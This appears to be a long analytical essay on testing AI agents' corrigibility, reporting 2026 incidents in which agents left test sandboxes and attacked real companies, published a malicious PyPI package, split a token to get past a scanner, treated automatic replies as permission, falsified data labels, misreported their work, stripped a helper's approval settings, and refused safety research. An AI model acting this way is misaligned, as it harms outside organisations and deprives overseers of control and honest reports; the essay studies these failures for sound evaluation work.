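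The incident is fairly weak evidence of disobedience. AISI had not told the agents to leave strangers alone or to use the internet only for downloads, and it admits that evaluators had not realized until the incident that a model with alignment training needed such instructions. In some runs, a mistake in the task description also led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond its task. OpenAI adds that the tests used reduced safeguards that don't reflect ordinary deployment. But some agents went beyond their task even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

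The incident also resembles OpenAI's that month, including in the messages that agents left for each other. Most of the actions in the British incident came from another company's model in another organisation's test, so a quirk of OpenAI's training can't explain both. AISI also reported in July that every model it had tested for out-of-scope shortcuts attempted them. The models didn't reliably disclose this when asked, and often didn't mention it in their chain of thought.

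### AISI's simulated version

AISI then built a simulation of this kind of attack to test whether the agent would carry out a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target by tampering with software that the target relies on. Other language models write everything that the agent's tools return, so the agent can't reach a real network. In the simulation, the agent gets a difficult hacking challenge, earlier attempts have failed, and somebody seems to have left the internet on by accident.

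Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented people to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews.

AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers here too. That was the right choice for a test of disposition, because the test would otherwise have partly measured the classifiers. However, 29.2 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how often a customer's agent would do this.

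The result depends heavily on what the agent is told about its limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent, when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was in bounds. When they ruled it out more explicitly, the figure fell to 2 of 500, or 0.4 per cent. The difference between 12 and 29.2 per cent suggests that other details of the set-up matter too, so the exact numbers deserve less weight than the pattern. Clear limits remove most of the behaviour, as they did in the shutdown tests, but not all of it. In AISI's later account, Astra still occasionally completed attacks when its instructions restricted it to a list of local targets.

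Astra often asked for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. According to the system card, Astra asked in 81 per cent of cases and went ahead with only automatic replies in 27 per cent. The automatic message told Astra to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic. The robot in the off-switch game also defers by asking, but an agent that asks and then treats any reply as approval shows little deference. A developer testing for deference therefore has to include cases where the reply is a refusal, or where no person replies at all.

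AISI's main reservation is that Astra often suspected the environment was simulated and may have acted differently as a result. If Astra attacks only what it correctly believes is simulated, the results are much less worrying.

### OpenAI's tests of restrictions

In OpenAI's own tests, Astra stayed within limits far better than Sol. The company ran the main set of tests without the safeguards it uses in its released products.

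In one test, Auto-review, a second model that checks risky commands, has just refused a command and told the agent not to try anything similar. With Sol and Astra set to reason for as long as possible, Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5 per cent of runs, mostly by retrying much the same command, and Astra never did. In 0.3 per cent of cases, Sol exploited a gap in a badly configured Auto-review. In a similar test, the agent meets a warning from the environment, such as a message denying access. Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent, although most of these situations had low stakes.

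Another test uses the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the benchmark behind the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI planted a second copy of the flag in a nearby system that the agent was not authorised to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4 per cent of runs. Astra mounted no such attack, even though it solved the real task in only 1.3 per cent of runs.

This is good evidence, because Astra clearly had to give something up to accept the limit. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on planted bait of this kind, though it did penalise cheating in other tasks. It also says it wrote the Auto-review and warning tests after Astra had finished training. Astra therefore can't have simply memorised the right behaviour for each test. OpenAI rightly cautions that the bait consisted of only two services.

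Oddly, Astra does much better than Sol here but much worse in AISI's simulation. Skill may explain part of the difference, because AISI's headline figure counts completed attacks, and a less capable model could fail to complete an attack it was willing to try. Whatever the reason, a developer who had run only one of the two sets of tests would have badly misjudged which model keeps to its limits.

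OpenAI also tested the models on workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Sol caused an unwanted outcome in 18.8 per cent of cases and Astra in 3.4 per cent. When the models had a written policy on when to stop and ask the user, the rates were 8.0 per cent for Sol and 3.0 per cent for Astra. Even with the policy, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3 per cent of the relevant cases and sent unauthorised messages to outsiders in 1.4 per cent. OpenAI designed these cases to cause mistakes, so the rates should be lower in ordinary work. Still, the rate of unauthorised messages is close to what the research agent's developer needs to know before giving the agent an email account.

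The largest test replays 54,218 past tasks from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. OpenAI kept each conversation as it was up to the last turn, had each model produce that turn, and used another model to simulate the tools. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 tasks for Sol and 34 for Astra. Serious misbehaviour means actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one of Astra's flagged tasks, the agent changed a script that had stopped it from releasing unreviewed code. The user had asked for an emergency release but hadn't asked the agent to change the script.

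### Tests of honesty towards overseers

An agent that misreports its work is harder to correct, even if it doesn't resist correction. If the research agent's report leaves out that its new storage method failed on two machines, the engineer has no reason to step in. OpenAI found that Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra in tasks selected to elicit this behavior. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to disclose this ten times as often as Astra.

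Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol did so in 36 of 100. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a person. Apollo does not regard Astra's low rate of falsification as substantial evidence that the model is well aligned. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on the reasoning setting.

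AISI tests whether models undermine correction more directly, by sabotaging AI safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, it tested four frontier models as coding assistants inside an AI company and found no confirmed sabotage. Two Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, frequently refused to help with the research. AISI also ran its sabotage tests on Astra and found no sabotage and very few refusals. An open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage, because staff can see it and give the work to someone else. But Soares and colleagues would prefer a system that assists with its own correction, and a model that won't help with safety research falls short of that.

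### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, because of its results in internal tests. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was worse than the old one in two areas. One was deception, since it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. The other was what OpenAI calls scope authorisation: the model would go ahead with a task without asking the user's permission, and at times it tried to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

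In this decision about access, tests of the model's disposition outweighed its usefulness. No barrier had failed, and OpenAI said the model was not among those whose training it had paused after the escape of 20 September. Altman called the decision "normal course", saying the model wouldn't have been good for users. That may understate the decision's significance. Less than a month before, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra with a system card that reported many improvements in honesty and scope, and the next version did worse on both. Good results in these areas evidently don't carry over from one version to the next, so a developer has to repeat the tests for each new model, including those OpenAI hopes to train from the same base.

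On 17 November, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for its next release. The summary that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes the two new models as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to omit known obstacles when they report on their work, and OpenAI still released them. thezvi argues that similar scores amount to falling behind, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow as models improve. A more capable model can also do more damage at the same failure rate, so a developer should want the rate to fall with each release.

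### Retraining, successors and long runs

These tests cover some requirements of corrigibility much better than others. No test in the alignment section of the GPT-6 Astra card has the model face shutdown, retraining or replacement, but MIRI's disputed example of a model that resisted changes to its goals concerns retraining. DeepMind's variation on the shutdown test includes a replacement only as the reason for the shutdown, and the model doesn't have to help build its successor or hand over to it.

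The requirement that an agent's sub-agents remain correctable also has no dedicated test here, although the Codex replay produced a relevant failure by chance. A user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing code checks and merge the results when certain conditions were met. Without being asked, Astra gave the helper every available permission across the chat, code and task systems, and turned off the setting that required approval for each action. Nothing suggested that Astra planned to escape oversight, but it had created a second agent that ran every hour with fewer limits than its own. A developer could test this properly by asking a model to build many such helpers and counting how many keep their approval settings and a working stop command.

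Researchers have given even less attention to whether agents help repair safety measures. An agent fails the Auto-review test if it exploits a gap in the reviewer, but it would pass if it noticed the gap and told nobody, even though Soares and colleagues would want it to report the gap.

Tests can run for a day or more. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to break into a simulated company network that AISI had built with strong defences. AISI was measuring hacking ability, but the same set-up could test corrigibility if somebody ordered the agent to stop at hour 40, when it had the most work to lose, or narrowed its permitted targets halfway through. The Codex replay can't test this, because each model produces only the last turn of a conversation whose earlier turns are fixed.

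| Requirement | Tests that bear on it | Main results | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept shutdown | Palisade's maths problems, with DeepMind's variations | Three models resisted in 88–95% of runs; clear instructions removed nearly all of it | Newer models, and work that is costly to abandon |
| Accept retraining or replacement | The experiment cited by MIRI | One model resisted changes to its goals; later ones did not | Retraining and handover in the GPT-6 Astra card's alignment tests |
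| Stay within limits while working | OpenAI's restriction tests; AISI's incident and simulation | Astra left the bait alone in every run, but completed supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of AISI's | Limits that change partway through a task |
| Do not deceive or manipulate overseers | Coding reports, the broken search tool, Apollo's data labels, the Claude 4 blackmail scenario | Astra more honest than Sol; GPT-6.1 Astra worse than GPT-6 Astra | Manipulation of an overseer over a long working relationship |
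| Repair or report broken safety measures | Auto-review, in part | Astra did not exploit the gap | Whether a model reports a fault without being asked |
| Keep sub-agents and successors correctable | One flagged case in the Codex replay | Astra turned off a helper's approval setting | Any systematic count |
| Remain corrigible over runs of a day or more | None; AISI's 42.6-hour runs measured hacking ability | None | Stop orders and new limits late in a long run |

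## Whether behaviour in simulation predicts behaviour outside it

Nearly all these test results come from simulated worlds or staged tasks. A developer who relies on them for the access decision has to infer that a system that behaved safely in simulation will also behave safely outside it. This inference fails if the system behaved well only because it suspected a test. It also fails if the system mistakes the real world for another simulation, or if the real world contains situations that the simulation left out.

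### When a model suspects a test

The easiest way to measure evaluation awareness is to read a model's chain of thought and count how often it mentions that it may be in a test. In 2025, a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a rise in evaluation awareness from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. In 2026, Apollo reported 41 to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. These figures come from different models, so they don't measure a rate of growth. But a developer can no longer assume that a frontier model will mistake a test for real work.

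Counting how often a model mentions that it might be in a test misses any suspicion it doesn't write down, which matters more as models do more of their thinking without words. The count also doesn't show whether the model can actually tell tests from real work, unless it is compared with the same count from real use. Suppose the research agent mentions a possible test in 45 per cent of its simulated runs. If it does the same in 45 per cent of its runs on real work, it probably can't tell the two apart, and so can't be saving its good behaviour for tests. If the figure on real work is 2 per cent, the developer has a serious problem, because the agent could be doing exactly that.

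Researchers can also stop a run partway and ask the model whether its surroundings are real. When Anthropic did this with its Mythos 5 model, the answers changed with the wording of the question. In 13 per cent of its answers, the model admitted that its actions might do real harm. This rose to 27 per cent when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators wouldn't read. Anthropic also used a natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's activations into a paragraph of plain text. The text may reveal doubts that the model hasn't written down, but it can also contain fabrications, so Anthropic treats it as weak evidence.

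The most useful method for an access decision is to edit the evidence the model sees about whether it is in a test, then run it again from the same point. If the model acts the same whether the evidence points to a test or to the real world, its awareness of being tested does little to distort the results. If its behaviour changes, the developer needs to know in which direction.

Suppose two models each misbehave in 5 per cent of simulated runs, and each takes half of those runs for tests. A *cautious* model behaves better when it suspects a test. It misbehaves in 1 per cent of the runs it takes for tests and 9 per cent of the runs it takes for real. A *careless* model thinks nothing matters in a test, so its rates are the other way round. How often each misbehaves outside depends on how often it takes real work for a test:

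| Model | Simulated runs, half taken for tests | Real runs, 10% taken for tests | Real runs, 80% taken for tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious when it suspects a test | 5% | 8.2% | 2.6% |
| Careless when it suspects a test | 5% | 1.8% | 7.4% |

The simulation's 5 per cent could be too high or too low, and the developer can't tell which without studying what the model believes. Most discussion of evaluation awareness is about the cautious model, but several of the 2026 incidents look more like the careless one.

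### Making tests harder to recognise

Developers can try to remove the clues that a model could use to recognise a test. OpenAI's replay of past Codex tasks does this fairly well, because the conversations come from real work and only the last turn is simulated. Tests of hacking skill are harder to disguise. Irregular, which builds such tests for AI developers, argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that they sometimes need controlled internet access. Real attackers use the internet, so a scenario without it is a poor guide to what an attacker could do with the model. Live internet access does the most to make a test convincing, but it is also the easiest way for the model to get out of the test.

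More realistic simulations may make a model less likely to recognise a test, but they may also make it more likely to mistake the real world for one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) points out that hacking tests commonly include realistic details, so a realistic target isn't clear evidence to a model that the target is real. A model that has attacked hundreds of convincing fake companies has some reason to think that the next convincing company is fake.

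*Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) proposes avoiding the problem by testing agents that don't know what a simulation is. The agents would spend their whole lives in simulated worlds resembling fantasy games, with magic in place of technology, and would have no words for computation or simulation. Developers would watch whether an agent that gained great power used it to help others or only itself. They would let very little information out of the simulation, in some cases only a score.

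Cannell worries more about agents' religion than about their escaping. An agent that expects a god to judge it after death has a reason to behave well whatever its character, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of good character. This is a form of evaluation awareness. He would therefore design worlds whose religions don't promise rewards for altruism, or whose gods judge people by arbitrary rules unrelated to altruism.

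An agent can't fake good behaviour for a test it has no concept of, so the idea is sound for the agents Cannell has in mind. It suits language models poorly because their training text is full of computers, simulations and stories about people who discover their world is fake. Cannell rules out testing an advanced system that has digested much of the internet, because it might be hard to contain and its awareness would spoil the test. A developer could filter the training text, but the research agent can't learn about databases without learning about computers.

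Cannell's method also tests a design more than a particular agent. Once a design had passed, the developer would train a new agent of that design for use in the real world, which Cannell estimates would take about one extra training run. The new agent would know far more than the agents that passed, and it would know about simulations. The developer would still have to assume that the tested agents' good behaviour carries over to the new one.

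### When tests reached real companies

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its evaluation runs for cases where a model had reached the internet. It found six runs where models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. It later found a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

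All four incidents happened in hacking tests that Irregular had built. Each test gave the model a fictional scenario and told it to retrieve a flag from another machine. The prompts set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. They also said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

In one of these tests, the name Irregular invented for a company matched a real web address. The instructions gave the model this name along with the internal addresses of the simulated target. Nearly all runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful the model targeted the real site. According to Irregular, incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. A developer who read only the first hour of a few hundred runs would probably have found nothing wrong.

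Other developers' models also attacked real companies' systems during tests. In a statement in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta says that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave a Meta model internet access and that the model exploited a weakness in another company's service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites an unnamed source who says it changed the company's internal systems. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that OpenAI models also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular.

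Meta has not said what its model believed about its target, and it wouldn't give NPR (2026) more details about what the model had done. Almost all the public evidence about what a model believed therefore comes from Anthropic, which has published two conflicting accounts.

### What Anthropic's models believed

In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the exercise. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It was also somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped once it realised its target was real.

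Anthropic withdrew much of this in a later assessment, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they had written. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in a biased way to justify continuing, and were reckless in pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

Claude Opus 4.7 is the simplest case because it recognised that the company was real. It assumed the company was a permitted target because it could reach it from the exercise network and the names matched. In four runs it attacked the company, extracting passwords and reaching a database with several hundred rows of real data. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Opus 4.7 would have passed a test that only checked whether it could recognise the real world, despite being wrong about what it was permitted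 to do.

Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to interpret. It had read that an employee of its fictional target regularly installed a certain piece of software. No package with that name existed yet on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so the model decided to publish a malicious one. To register, it needed an email address, and many email providers required a phone number. It looked for money and cryptocurrency to buy a number, and eventually found a free email service that PyPI accepted. Fifteen real systems, all apparently security scanners, installed the package. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

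Early on, Mythos 5 wrote that the registry's defences seemed like "the REAL internet" and that publishing the package there would be wrong. It then changed its mind, because it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the sites' security certificates and took the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was staged. When the scanners began installing its package, it took them for scripted characters.

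Anthropic tested whether this was an honest mistake. It showed each piece of evidence from the run separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgement about only 1 per cent or so. Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to the plan, the model said yes in up to 88 per cent of its answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never said yes, although the evidence that the internet was real had only grown.

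Signs of a real system, edited into the evidence just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, raised from about 11 to 88 per cent the share of re-runs in which it wrote that the target might be real. But it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45 per cent of re-runs, the same as before. It stopped using its original route to upload the package only when the evidence included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, and in 22 per cent of those re-runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. So what Mythos 5 wrote about its surroundings seems to have had little influence on what it did, unless the evidence left no room for doubt.

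Anthropic's internal research model did try to find out where it was. When its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, the model went looking for it, reached the internet, and spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether what it had found was real. It wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet. It then broke into neighbouring systems, which it took for other contestants' targets. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

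This was the stop that had encouraged Anthropic in July. When researchers re-ran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of cases. It always stopped when they added to its reasoning that the company was real, and never when they added that the internet was simulated. This is the careless model from the table, and its behaviour outside simulation depends heavily on whether it recognises that it is outside.

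Instructions that gave the research model a command for ending a broken task without penalty helped more than any evidence about whether its situation was real. The model used the command every time within four turns of finding its target gone. This suggests that some of the harm came from giving a persistent agent an impossible task and no way to quit. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also in this position.

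Reminders worked less well. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped immediately in 90 per cent of re-runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent if the reminder came three turns earlier. A run of several days has thousands of turns, so a developer can't assume that limits set at the start will still have much effect a day later.

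METR agreed to investigate the incidents independently, but these results are Anthropic's own, and the researchers relied heavily on language models to classify the answers. As Anthropic says, the comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than the individual percentages.

Anthropic found large differences in models' disposition to cause harm when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 per cent. Irregular argues that the incident with the real web address shows nothing notable about any particular model, since most frontier models could have broken into such a poorly protected site. That is a fair point about ability, but it doesn't account for these differences in disposition.

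The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. On the real internet, they might convince themselves of the same thing and act the same way, or they might recognise the difference and stop. Testing in simulation can't establish which they would do, because the surroundings are never real. Anthropic is therefore cautious about the 30 per cent.

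A model's false belief can also mislead its monitors. When Anthropic ran its new chain-of-thought monitors on the old transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. However, Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught these behaviours.

Better isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but it would not solve the problem when an agent is deliberately given real access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in the incident AISI reported, Mythos 5 had intentionally been given internet access and took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. Before an agent gets a real mailbox, it therefore needs to be tested on what it does when it is unsure whether something is real. The safest response is to treat it as real. Anthropic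 had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution, but it has since added one to its pre-release tests.

### Situations the simulation left out

Even if a model always correctly identifies whether it is in a simulation, it may encounter situations outside that its tests never included. OpenAI described such a case in July 2026. It had given a few employees access to a model built to work on its own for very long periods, which had earlier disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. In use, the model failed in ways that the company's usual tests had missed.

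In one task, the model tried to beat the record in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions tell participants to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions. When the sandbox blocked it, it spent an hour looking for a way around the restriction, found one and posted its work publicly.

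Earlier models had given up at the same barrier, at least partly because they lacked persistence. OpenAI's tests could not distinguish this from respect for the limit until there was a more persistent model.

The case also resembles an attack through a web page. The model obeyed text in its working material that contradicted its operator. Nobody had written the contest rules to mislead an AI, but an attacker could write a page for that purpose. Developers should include hostile pages in simulated worlds, but those pages will contain only the tricks that the developers have thought of. Real attackers can study how the agent responds and quickly change the page.

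In another task, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful private solutions, and it tried to recover them from the server that scored the work. A scanner blocked its command because it contained an authentication token, which works like a password. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. It said openly that it was doing this to get past the scanner. A test that judges one action at a time might have missed this failure.

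OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new adversarial tests. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, much as Mythos 5 did with reminders, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. It reports that improving a model's results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in actual use. This is rare and valuable evidence that test results predict behaviour outside the test. But OpenAI gives no figures, and it built the tests from failures seen in the same kind of use, so the result is weak evidence about failures that nobody has seen yet.

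In one case that the new safeguards missed in OpenAI's replay, the model connected to machines on its user's account without a good reason and tried to connect to other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command to stop every process it was allowed to stop on a machine. That command did no damage because it timed out, so the low severity that OpenAI gave the missed cases was partly due to luck.

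The outside world also contains other companies' agents. Several contestants used the method from the model's GitHub post before OpenAI closed it, and six later record entries cite it. One was Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. It found the post, built on the method and credited the source. This exchange was harmless, but an agent could pass on a mistake or a malicious instruction in the same way. A stored copy of the web can't reproduce such an exchange, because nobody in it reacts to what the agent publishes.

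### Why developers can't calculate the answer

Engineers can use physics to predict, from tests on a scale model, how a full-sized bridge will behave, but nobody has an equivalent theory for AI. Pachocki writes that there is no satisfactory theory of generalisation, meaning how a model applies what it learned in training to new situations, and he thinks researchers are unlikely to find one soon without help from more powerful AI. He concludes that being able to test alignment methods by experiment is arguably even more important than the methods themselves.

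Pachocki starts with the two main ways of training a model to behave well. One is to reward good behaviour during RL, usually with another AI judging whether the model followed a written set of principles. This can work very well on average, but it depends on training covering enough kinds of situation. His example is the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents followed a rule against manipulating people while breaking into the company's servers. They had apparently learned the rule without the wider principle behind it.

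The other method trains a model to draw on the examples of good character it has already absorbed from text. Pachocki thinks this can break down when developers later train the model hard on difficult goals. The model may keep producing thoughts that sound well-meaning while distorting them to fit the goal. He suspects this happened in recent incidents with another company's model, which fits the description of Mythos 5.

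Anthropic looked for such a cause and didn't find it. Biased reasoning did appear in transcripts from RL, but the rate didn't rise during training, which suggests that the training tasks weren't directly rewarding it. Adding more alignment tasks to the training reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test. This counts somewhat against Pachocki's explanation, though it supports his broader point. Even with the training data, the transcripts and the model all available, Anthropic couldn't identify a single root cause for behaviour that had already happened, and predicting behaviour in a new setting is harder.

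Even without a theory, a developer can measure how accurate its past predictions were. Before each new model gets access, the developer could write down the failure rates it expects in real use, then compare them with the observed rates. If the simulated rates were too low by a factor of three for the last four models, the developer could triple the fifth model's simulated rates as a rough correction. A more persistent model could break the pattern, as OpenAI's did, but this would be better than assuming that simulated and real rates are equal.

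### Gradual access as evidence

OpenAI concluded from its long-running model that test conditions will never perfectly match real use. It says a developer should therefore start with limited access, watch closely, pause when something goes wrong, write new tests from the failures, and widen access only once the model passes. OpenAI followed these steps and reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access.

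This method's strength is that its evidence comes from the setting the access decision is about. The model deals with real tasks, software faults and colleagues, so the developer doesn't have to guess which ones to simulate. Most of the failures OpenAI describes would have been hard to invent in advance, and OpenAI caught them while only a few people were using the model.

The objection is that people outside the company take part in the experiment without agreeing to it. The contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun didn't know their contest had become part of a safety trial, and the post reached them even though access was internal and OpenAI was monitoring it. They benefited from the post, but something harmful could have got out the same way. In a letter prompted by Meta's incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) argues that the United States can't wait for a more consequential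 incident before it sets standards for testing, containment and disclosure. It warns that a more capable model could compromise critical infrastructure or financial systems. The letter is about leaks from tests, but its concern applies at least as much when a developer opens the connection on purpose.

Developers also can't rely on outsiders to report the damage. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the break-ins until Anthropic told them. A developer who widens access because nobody has complained may have victims who don't know they were harmed. Gradual access produces good evidence only if the developer itself can see what the agent does, and declining monitorability makes that harder.

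OpenAI is right that some real use is necessary, because neither a simulation nor a theory can replace it. But a developer can collect much of the evidence before outsiders bear any risk. It could connect the research agent to a real mailbox and let it read everything that arrives, including spam and attempts at manipulation, while an engineer holds every reply for review. The engineer would learn how often the agent writes something it shouldn't, without any stranger receiving it. The agent could then write freely to colleagues who have agreed to take part, and only after that to suppliers.

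This order has limits. An agent whose replies are held may notice that nobody answers and conclude that it is in a test. Each wider stage also gives the agent new options, so good behaviour towards colleagues is only partial evidence of how it will treat suppliers. The method also depends on early failures being small. It worked when a model posted a contest entry in the wrong place, but a developer can't learn by trial and error about a failure that does irreversible damage the first time.

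## How many clean test runs are enough

For failures that a developer can't tolerate even once, the best possible test record has none. But a system with a clean record may still fail at some rate, and statisticians can calculate how high that rate might be.

### The rule of three

Suppose the research agent has an unknown probability p of failing in any one run, where a failure might be an unauthorised email to a stranger. If the runs are independent, the chance that all n runs are clean is (1 − p)^n. The developer can then look for the highest failure rate at which such a record would still have a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

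(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After n clean runs, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. After 10,000 clean runs, the agent may still fail up to 3 times in 10,000. If the developer then releases 30,000 agents that do one run each, it should expect up to 9 failures. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the developer needs about 3 million clean runs. If each run takes three days, 30,000 copies running in parallel would need about 300 days.

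A bad system can also pass a short test by luck. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes an exam for robot skills in which a skill must get through 100 attempts without a safety abort. A skill that aborts 1 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of passing. A good skill can also fail by bad luck. One skill failed because of a single abort, but its abort rate was close to zero when the researchers tried it on 300 new layouts.

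Many safety tests of AI agents are shorter than this exam. In AISI's July tests, five models took no unsanctioned actions in a total of 44 runs, or about nine runs each if the runs were split equally. A model that misbehaved in 21 per cent of runs, as Mythos 5 did, would still complete nine runs without misbehaving about 12 per cent of the time.

A run also counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises them to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for side effects before drawing conclusions from a trial that recorded none. If a monitor catches only half of an agent's failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

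### From short runs to long ones

Suppose the 10,000 clean runs lasted an hour each. The risk of failure is then at most about 3 in 10,000 per hour. If the risk is the same in every hour, the probability of a failure in a 100-hour run is at most

1 − (1 − 0.0003)^100,

or about 3 per cent. The table shows how quickly longer runs use up the assurance from short ones.

| Clean one-hour runs | Highest failure rate per hour | Expected failures if 30,000 agents run for an hour | Highest probability of failure in a 100-hour run |
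|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 900 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 90 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 9 | 3% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.03 | 0.01% |

The hourly risk may well rise during a run. An agent can lose track of instructions it read at the start, and it has more time to collect passwords and find weaknesses. The July agents took more than 30 hours to get from their sandbox into Hugging Face's systems, and one-hour runs, however many, can't test what an agent does that late. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a changing risk requires even more testing, because the tester has to measure it separately at each stage of the mission. To show that the research agent's risk in its hundredth hour is below 3 in 10,000, the developer would need 10,000 clean runs of 100 hours each, or a million hours in total.

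The risk also depends on whether an agent keeps its progress after a setback. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) models a dangerous task as a chain of steps. If there are four steps and each attempt at a step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, an agent that returns to the beginning after every failure has about a 1 in 10 billion chance of finishing within 100 attempts. If it keeps each completed step, the chance is about 4 in a million, tens of thousands of times higher.

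The same test record can therefore support different claims. In one of the paper's examples, an evaluator tests each of four steps ten times and sees no successes. The evaluator wants 97.5 per cent confidence that an agent has at most a 1 per cent chance of completing the whole task. The record supports that claim for at least 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. An agent that saves notes, or reads notes left by other agents, is closer to the second case.

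### Agents that fail together

All these calculations assume independent runs, but copies of one model have the same weaknesses. They often have the same instructions and software too, and the July agents also exchanged messages. Statisticians describe this kind of dependence with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the runs are independent and 1 if they always have the same result. If every pair of runs has the same correlation, n runs give as precise an average as

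n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent runs. With an assumed correlation of 0.5, 1,200 agents carry about as much information as

1,200 / (1 + 1,199 × 0.5) ≈ 2

independent ones. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ. Even with a correlation of 0.01, the 1,200 agents are worth only about 92, and a million would be worth just under 100. The formula is exact for averages and only a rough guide to a record with no failures. Nobody has measured the correlation between the July agents, so the 0.5 is purely illustrative.

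Correlation also changes what an expected 9 failures means. The developer might see about 9 failures every time it releases 30,000 agents. Or it might see none in 999 releases and 9,000 in the next. The average is the same, but the second kind of risk is much worse.

A hidden shared cause can also make an agent much more likely to complete a long chain of steps than separate tests of each step suggest. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give the example of a two-step task in which both steps succeed if a hidden condition holds for the whole campaign and fail otherwise. If the condition holds 1 per cent of the time, tests of either step from a fresh start show a 1 per cent success rate. Multiplying the two rates suggests that an agent completes both steps once in 10,000 campaigns, but it does so once in 100.

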